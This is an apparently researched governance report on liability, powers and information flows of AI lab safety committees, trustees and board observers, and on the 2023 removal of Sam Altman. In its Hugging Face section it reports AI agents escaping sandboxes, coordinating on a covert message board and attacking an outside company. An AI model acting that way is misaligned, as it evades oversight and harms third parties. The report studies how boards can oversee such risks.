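The rule applies only to safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain called it the most important concession the states won, but regretted in its 2025 statement that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

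Paragraph 5 of the memorandum requires SSC members, as directors of the nonprofit, to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission." Neither the PBC's shareholders nor the public can enforce that duty. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the state's attorney general can sue the directors of a charitable corporation, and California's attorney general supervises charities that operate there. Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements to mean that either attorney general could intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission.

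So if the SSC ignored two warnings, its members would face an attorney general rather than shareholders hoping to recover money. An attorney general doesn't have to show that half the board is conflicted, and can ask a court to remove directors as well as make them pay. But attorneys general have small charity departments and political reasons to be selective about cases, and they may not learn of the warnings. Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum would be of limited use against an individual because only the state and the nonprofit are parties to it. To make a committee member pay, California would have to prove that the member had breached their own duties.

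Sections 102(b)(7) and 145 apply to nonprofits as well as companies. It is less clear whether an exculpation clause would stop an attorney general's claim for damages, because such clauses limit what directors owe to the corporation and its members, not to the state. The memorandum contains no promise to indemnify or insure SSC members. The Foundation can afford to do both, but nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, which would fall after a disaster. The attorneys general could have asked for a separate insurance policy for the committee, which would have cost little compared with the Foundation's assets.

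Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards. The training also has a legal effect, because bad faith depends on what a director knew. A director who is told every year that only the mission counts in safety decisions can't easily claim later to have misunderstood. The requirement doesn't cover Kolter or Christiano, who probably need it least, because neither is a director of the PBC.

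### Trustees and observers

Anthropic's trustees are harder to sue than its directors, because only the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. Delaware also lets a trust agreement protect trustees from liability for everything except "wilful misconduct", which its trust law defines as intentional wrongdoing, not recklessness. If Anthropic's trust agreement gives the full protection allowed, a trustee who recklessly ignored a warning would owe no damages, while a director who did the same might be acting in bad faith.

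Shareholders might also argue that the trust controls the company. A controlling shareholder owes some duties to other shareholders, and the 2025 Delaware statute defines the term broadly enough to include a holder that can elect a majority of the board. But the statute also frees controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness. In practice, a trustee's main legal worry should be a dispute with Anthropic or its investors over replacing directors, and the trustee would want the trust to have its own money for lawyers.

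Board observers, by contrast, can be sued on few grounds but have little automatic protection. In the main case on observers, *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), the company had sold shares to the public without disclosing that its main business had defaulted on a loan. Investors sued two board observers named in the offering papers, under a law that makes directors, and people who perform similar functions, liable for false statements in such papers. A federal appeals court ruled for the observers because they could not vote, they were not bound to serve the shareholders, and the shareholders could not remove them.

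Kolter and Christiano both attend the PBC's board as observers, and the ruling should help them if OpenAI lists its shares. It fits Kolter less well than an ordinary observer because he chairs a committee that can halt the PBC's products. An investor could argue that he does much of what a director does, even though he has no vote on the board. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, and OpenAI is based in California.

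Section 145 covers directors, officers, employees and agents, and an observer may be none of these. D&O policies don't always cover observers. An observer therefore needs a contractual promise of indemnification and needs to be named in the insurance policy. The Foundation's protection for its own directors would probably cover Kolter's work on the SSC, but it might not cover what he says or learns at the PBC's board meetings. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum, which gives him his rights as an observer, contains no promise to indemnify him if someone sues him for using them.

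### Whether protection encourages candour

The usual argument for protecting directors from personal liability is that fear of being sued makes them less useful. Someone who could lose their house for misjudging a test for bioweapons risk might refuse the seat or resign at the first bad result, although resigning carries its own legal risks. Those who stayed might say little in meetings to avoid creating evidence against themselves. A protected director can write "I think this fix will fail" and still vote for the launch later if the managers persuade them otherwise.

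The usual objection is that people who don't pay for their mistakes take less care to avoid them. *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) studied companies listed in Toronto, which had to disclose their coverage. Share prices reacted worse to acquisitions announced by companies with more insurance, and those companies seemed to overpay. This doesn't prove that insurance made anyone careless, because companies planning risky deals may buy more of it. Buying a business is also very different from reviewing a safety test, so the finding may not apply to safety directors.

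For a safety committee, the amount of protection probably matters less than what would cause a director to lose it. The oversight duty makes it legally risky to know about a problem and do nothing, so a director can reduce the risk either by acting or by not finding out. *Marchand* discourages deliberate ignorance by requiring some reporting system for the most important risks, but a quarterly briefing with little detail might satisfy a court. The duty is meant to keep the committee informed, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to discourage blunt written warnings from staff, because shareholders could use those warnings in a lawsuit.

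Weakening indemnification or insurance would not fix this, and would drive away the people a developer most needs. It would be better to make inattention harder to hide. A developer could require the committee to answer every written safety warning in its minutes, naming those who took part and giving the reasons for the decision. Following this rule after the failed bioweapons test would take perhaps an hour. Directors who did so would have strong evidence that they acted in good faith, whether they chose to launch or to wait, and an attorney general or a shareholder could easily notice a missing answer.

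## What a safety committee can stop and what it gets to know

Insurance and indemnification are of little use if directors never learn that a model failed a bioweapons safety test, or can't act on it when they do. On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seems to have more power over a release than any other group of outsiders at a large AI developer. Much less is public about what its members learn, and how soon, than about their formal powers.

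### Five steps open to the SSC

If the SSC hears about the failed test a week before the launch, its members can respond in five ways, listed here from mildest to most severe. Their powers come from the memorandum with the California Attorney General and from an unpublished written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024.

| Step | Main source of the power | What remains undefined |
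|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | The 2024 consent, which covers "overseeing and reviewing" safety practices | How soon staff must answer |
| Demand data | The consent, and paragraph 13, which gives the nonprofit reasonable access to the PBC's staff and research | Whether members can go straight to the people who ran a test |
| Request a delay | The consent, as OpenAI described it in 2024 | What happens if the managers refuse |
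| Require mitigation, such as a stronger safeguard | Paragraph 11 | Whether this covers training and internal use |
| Halt a release | Paragraph 11, backed by a contract under paragraph 9 | What counts as a release, and who can lift the halt |

Paragraph 11 is unusually strong because it lets the committee require mitigation or stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Managers therefore couldn't defend a launch date by arguing that the risk shown by a failed test was just below a threshold.

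Paragraph 9 adds an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions, which the nonprofit and the PBC were to write into a contract. If the committee is slow or badly informed, an approval right protects the public better than a power to halt, because a model stays unreleased until the SSC's members agree, rather than going out unless they act in time. The memorandum contains both powers, but it ties the approval right to "current practice" before the reorganisation, which outsiders can't check. The contract probably settles the matter, but OpenAI has not published it, though it had to send California a copy.

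Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring agreements, and Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not updating it to include the SSC's power to require mitigation. An employee who had read only the framework might think the committee can review decisions but not change them.

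The biggest gap concerns models that OpenAI does not release. The consent covers oversight of "model development and deployment", but paragraph 11 names only one mitigation measure, halting a release. "Mitigation measures" could well include stopping a training run or a dangerous internal test, though the PBC's lawyers could argue that it doesn't.

### Kolter's testimony

The main public evidence of how the SSC uses these powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted, he said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its members had asked for information or more data before their final review, which also delayed the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

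The delays caused by the SSC's questions may be the better evidence of its power. They suggest that managers wait for the SSC to finish its review before they launch, as they would if they needed its approval. In the example, the committee might get most of the time it needs just by asking to see the full test results.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. It also doesn't know whether OpenAI made the models safer during the delays. The formal requests could also date from before the reorganisation, in which case they are weak evidence of how the new structure works.

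Kolter told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee could "request delays", and he also used the word "request" in court, although the memorandum lets the committee *require* mitigation. He may only have been polite, since a chair who can order a delay rarely has to. His wording could also mean that the SSC has never tested its strongest powers.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or equally that the committee has asked only for delays that hardly affect the company, such as an extra week for a model with no fixed launch date. A dispute over the failed bioweapons test, with a competitor about to launch, would reveal far more about the SSC's power than these two unopposed requests.

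### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI promised in 2024 that the SSC would get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, according to its *Update on safety and security practices*. The break-in at Hugging Face tested how well information reaches the committee when an incident starts during an internal experiment.

The table shows the main dates. Most were collected by Not For Private Gain from OpenAI's reports and the press. The agents in the table are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

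| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other began using an improvised message board. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. |
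| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run. |

The message board dates from the same day as Kolter's testimony, and he almost certainly knew nothing about it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July disclosure that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls over its infrastructure, so the committee knew about the incident by then. OpenAI does not appear to have published when it first told the members. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether they had heard about any of the earlier failures.

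The safety committee probably couldn't have learned much before the managers did. Accounts differ on when the company itself found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. Both accounts could be true if the security team noticed the activity but did not connect it with Hugging Face.

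After the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said on 24 July that the SSC was overseeing the company's review of the incident, as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). This oversight is useful, but it happens after the harm. OpenAI also promised to take the finished review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

The SSC's power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to stop an internal evaluation, and paragraph 11 leaves unclear whether it has that power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that the company uses only internally, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, covers internal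 use in only some cases.

A committee can be uninformed even if nobody hides anything from it. The team that saw the message board did not think it was important, and people rarely brief directors on things they consider unimportant. A failed bioweapons test is much easier to escalate because somebody designed the test to give a clear warning.

OpenAI could require staff to report some kinds of event to the SSC whether or not they seem serious. For example, staff could have one day to tell the committee about any agent that gets out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where OpenAI tests it. Under that rule, the committee might have received a report in June, at least two weeks before the attack.

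The drawback is the number of reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Five part-time directors, each working about an afternoon a week, would struggle to sort through 80 reports, but one full-time employee could do it and pass on the worst.

### The pauses in August

After the incident, OpenAI paused two weeks of training that was preparing models for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also suspended many projects involving Astra, its next major model, until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

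It is unclear whether the SSC required these pauses, approved them or merely heard about them. If it required them, OpenAI missed a good opportunity to show that the committee's power extends to training.

OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, because the framework contained no specific safeguards for such models. It classed Astra as critical and restarted its largest run before finishing the update, and Not For Private Gain objected to that order. The model had some protection, since OpenAI was working on new safeguards in the meantime. But the SSC had no written standard to hold the managers to, and part-time directors need such a standard more than the company's engineers do.

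### What OpenAI has published since September

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in early September, and none seems to have appeared since. The group had asked OpenAI to include when and how the SSC had used its powers, what it learned about the incidents, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

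OpenAI has published a good deal about its safeguards. In November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the list of posts in OpenAI's *Safety*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and describes how the company contains and monitors models from training onwards. Better tools for stopping a workload would also help the SSC, since an order to halt an experiment is only useful if somebody can carry it out quickly, but outsiders can't learn from them what the committee has done.

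The most detailed public criticism now comes from California, which negotiated the memorandum. Its November lawsuit names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models. He argued that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found.

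The state is suing over public nuisance and unfair competition, so it does not have to prove that any director neglected a duty. But the case could reveal when the SSC first heard about the message board, if the state obtains the committee's minutes.

### Staff and lawyers

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff.

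The committee is entitled to support. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could probably have had several researchers by now if the Foundation's board had insisted. But nine of that board's eleven directors also sit on the board of the PBC, which would have to give up the researchers.

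Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not think the Foundation needs them. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which it makes sense for the PBC to do, but his description leaves out the oversight the Foundation had promised two states.

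Researchers on loan from the PBC would know the models well, but would return to working for the managers whose work they had been checking. Staff hired by the Foundation would be more independent but need longer to learn how OpenAI works. The SSC could use both, with the Foundation's staff deciding what to ask and the borrowed researchers helping to find the answers.

The committee also needs its own lawyer. If Kolter wanted to stop an internal evaluation, he would need advice on whether paragraph 11 allows it, and the PBC's lawyers would have an obvious interest in the answer. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel. The memorandum gives some reason for doubt, because Renny Hwang, who signed it for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, a company on the business side.

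The quality of the SSC's information also depends on the PBC's own safety teams. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, counted four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere without weakening that work, but a committee with no staff has to work out again who knows what after each change.

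### Why Christiano joined

Christiano gives the SSC a second member who can read a technical report without help. He wrote in his statement that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it "rises to the occasion". He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the figures as subjective beliefs.

Christiano gave two main reasons for his worry. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, which could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind. Developers also train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. He thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. California is suing the foundation that Christiano, an SSC member, helps to run, and its complaint repeats one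 of his sentences about the risk almost word for word, attributing it to "current and former employees".

Both of his worries are about what happens inside a developer, possibly long before a release, where the SSC's powers are least clear. He did write that developers should slow down when necessary, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risks.

Christiano also asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC doesn't meet that standard, because nearly everything known about its decisions comes from a few sentences Kolter said in court. Publishing the number of delays each year and the reasons for each would be a modest start, and it need not reveal trade secrets.

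### The right to inspect records

A director who distrusts a briefing can use section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware court held that a company generally can't withhold even its lawyers' advice from a director. The company can withhold it once the director and the board are clearly adversaries, though a safety director might want the advice most at that point.

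The right covers the company on whose board the director sits, which for Kolter is the Foundation and not the PBC.

| Safety director | Right to the developer's records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Statutory, as directors of the PBC | They may have to sue |
| Kolter | Contractual, under paragraph 10 | Mostly what the PBC's board receives |
| Christiano | Whatever terms came with his observer's seat | Paragraph 10 protects only the chair |
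| Narasimhan and Liddell | Statutory, as directors of Anthropic | They may have to sue |
| Anthropic's trustees | None of their own, though the trust has a shareholder's right | Mostly formal documents, such as minutes |

Paragraph 10 is generous for an observer because it covers the PBC board's meetings and papers and its committees' meetings. But it gives the observer only information that someone has already given the board. The observer would have received the responders' advice of 27 June under paragraph 10 only if a manager had thought it worth sending to the directors.

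The restructuring agreements kept the SSC's chair off the PBC's board to make him more independent, but this left him with a weaker right to the PBC's records than three of his colleagues have. He can ask one of them to demand a document, which works while they agree with him. If they wanted to approve the launch and he didn't, he would have to rely on the Foundation's broader rights under paragraph 13, which the Foundation's board controls. OpenAI could fix this by giving every SSC member the same right to inspect the PBC's records that a PBC director has.

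### Employees and outside evaluators

A right to documents is most useful to someone who knows which ones to ask for, and employees are usually the people who can tell them. In October 2026 the SSC received a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned the committee that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

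They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. They were also responding to rumours about a board-level memo and to questions about an executive's email account. The SSC would need to hear OpenAI's side before deciding who was right. Without its own staff or lawyer, it would have to get much of OpenAI's side from the managers who dismissed them.

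Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the effect on other employees matters to the committee. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members, so at least some directors had been hearing from researchers directly. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may be less willing to talk to directors. Some laws give employees a protected way to report dangers, and may require their reports to reach directors. But a worried researcher is more likely to start with an informal remark than a legal report.

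Outside evaluators could partly make up for this. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers, among other things, when the evaluators may publish and how they may talk to employees.

Critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the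 company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms also give Apollo some independence. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but agreed that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

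What assessors can tell the SSC matters more to it than what they can publish. Its members already have a duty of confidentiality, so there is little reason to redact their copy of a report. The committee could also settle disputes over assessors' access, which would be better than leaving them to the managers whose work the assessors are checking.

Assessors won't catch everything either. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents' judgement was much worse than a person's. If full-time specialists had this much trouble, a director who spends an afternoon reading a summary has almost no chance of finding a problem that the staff have missed.

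### Anthropic's safety and risk committee and trust

Anthropic has no equivalent of paragraph 11. Reuters' account of its listing documents, published by KSL, mentions no power for its safety and risk committee to stop a release. Under Delaware law, a board committee can use the board's powers only as far as the board or the bylaws allow, so whether the committee can stop a release depends on its charter. Listed companies must publish any charters of their audit, pay and nominating committees, but the rule doesn't cover safety committees.

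If the charter gives the committee no such power, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to take the failed test to the full board, where four of the seven directors could order the managers to wait. This would be slower than an SSC halt and would need two more votes. Its one advantage is that the people deciding would be directors of the company that built the model, with a statutory right to see its records.

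A two-member committee can also deadlock, and if one member is travelling, the other has nobody to discuss the test with. Neither member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan's background is relevant because he trained as a physician and runs a company that sometimes has to stop drug trials for safety reasons.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before going ahead, they had to share with the board and trustees their decision, the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback on it. Anthropic has since revised the policy and now also publishes periodic risk reports.

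Under the 2024 rule, the directors and trustees would have learned of the failed test before the launch if the report described it plainly. The rule did not require their approval. A report sent on Friday evening for a Monday launch would have met the requirement and left them almost no time to object. A minimum notice period, perhaps a week, would make the rule much more useful.

Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. As with the SSC, it is unclear when Anthropic's directors and trustees learned of this. The trust may be better placed than the SSC to ask, since its budget seems large enough to pay for staff, but it would ask as a shareholder and has no power over the experiments.

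Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-level access before Altman did, according to thezvi. One result is a METR report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's model development. NPR credited the report with raising concern about the pace of progress. If evaluators like METR could also take urgent findings straight to Narasimhan and Liddell, the committee would have a source of information that Anthropic's managers don't control.

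## The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, senior executives privately gave OpenAI's outside directors evidence against Sam Altman, the chief executive. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed him. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and two of the three outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were giving up their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and refuse his return, but pressure from staff and investors made that power very hard to use.

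### The vote and the five days

The nonprofit's board had six members, and four votes were enough:

| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | Board seat after the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and seat | None until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Lost his seat, then quit | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to dismiss | None |
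| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to dismiss | Kept it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss | Gave it up |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss | Gave it up |

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who had not known of the plan, quit in protest.

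Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, backed Altman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft needed only 24 hours to complete the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Murati tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

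More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a magazine article about Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Some signatories stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming tender offer, in which employees could sell their shares to investors.

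Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Legally she had a point, because the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission and not to the survival of its business. But employees who heard the remark could easily conclude that the board would let their jobs disappear. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later called the pressure from a company lawyer an "intimidation tactic".

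On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Nobody could have voted the three outside directors off the old board. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the three were a majority of the four remaining directors.

### What the directors accused Altman of

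Toner gave her fullest account in a 2024 interview, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* published the transcript. Besides a general pattern of withholding information and lying, she made four specific allegations:

- Altman did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the directors learned of it on Twitter.
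- He did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while describing himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He gave them inaccurate information, more than once, about the company's few formal safety processes.
- In October 2023 he lied to other directors to get Toner off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI.

McCauley gave a similar account in a deposition played to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described lies, resistance to oversight, and senior leaders' complaints. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

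The written evidence was narrower than these accounts might suggest. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo about Altman as a disappearing email. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. It "didn't occur" to him to speak to several people whose experiences the memo described. In 2025 he still thought second-hand knowledge was useful, but as a reason to investigate further. Murati's testimony supports part of the memo, but the directors relied heavily on one executive, who then worked to reverse their decision.

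Altman disputes the accusations. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The New Yorker reported that when the directors pressed him after the dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, people on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall the remark but did not deny it, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*.

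### How much of it was about safety

Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the reason for the dismissal was a lack of trust, not AI safety (The Decoder, *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*).

Some of the accusations, though, concerned safety oversight. Toner argued that inaccurate reports made it basically impossible for the board to know how well the safety processes were working. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom they had hired, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

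But Schizer assumed the lawyers' facts were correct. Sutskever's memo covered a dispute over the same review, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it or whether Altman had opposed it.

The directors were reacting to a problem that concerned safety only indirectly. They had stopped believing Altman, who told them whether models were safe. The equivalent for a committee considering the failed bioweapons test would be to doubt everything the managers reported about any test. Such distrust is a serious problem for a safety director, but it is much harder to demonstrate to employees than a single bad result.

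### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, and that the board had the discretion to dismiss him. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

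WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting him respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That conclusion does not show that the dismissal was wrong, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without showing that it has to. The summary also leaves open the main factual dispute, whether Altman misled the directors. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that even employees could not read it.

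Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. They had joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman, so a finding against him would have undermined the agreement that gave them their seats. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. When Toner made her allegations in 2024, Taylor replied by citing the review and the more than 95% of employees who had supported Altman's return, but he did not address her examples.

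In a November 2026 interview, Toner said that "of course" she would dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy.

### The missing explanation

Many people blamed the board's silence for its defeat. Nadella testified that the directors never explained the dismissal to him. He guessed that "jealousies" were behind it and called the affair "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that the reason was still unclear to outsiders days later. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup".

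A detailed statement would surely have won over some employees, but it would probably not have been enough by itself. Several people who needed no explanation signed the letter anyway, including Sutskever, who had written the memo, and Murati, who had supplied its evidence. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Sarkariforms reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. By then these people were asking whether OpenAI would survive, and proof of Altman's dishonesty would not have answered that.

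### Poor information from management

According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that she wasn't surprised to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter because she was used to the board not being "very informed". The board's lack of information helps explain why the directors dismissed Altman, but much less why they lost. If they had received reliable reports, they might have had no reason to dismiss him, or might have settled smaller disputes years earlier. Once they had dismissed him, knowing more about the Startup Fund would not have kept 700 people from leaving.

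The board might have waited or tried something milder if it had known more about the staff. Sutskever worked among them and still did not expect them "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. A director who talked regularly with researchers and engineers could have corrected him.

### Secrecy and lack of preparation

The directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Toner thought that if Altman suspected the plan, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board. The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Sutskever's deposition makes this fear look reasonable. He had once supported removing Toner himself, and he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but waited until departures left the board without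 a majority "obviously friendly" to Altman.

But the secrecy left the directors without a successor to Altman who would support them. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors did not consult OpenAI's largest investors either. According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic only after the dismissal, and Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

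Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. An experienced adviser might have suggested putting Altman on leave while a law firm investigated, which would have addressed most of WilmerHale's later criticisms. The directors could also have asked Murati for her public support before they voted, and reconsidered if she refused. Better preparation alone might have changed the outcome, and it was the improvement most within the directors' control. But Microsoft could still have offered jobs to everyone who disliked the result.

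### The employees' shares

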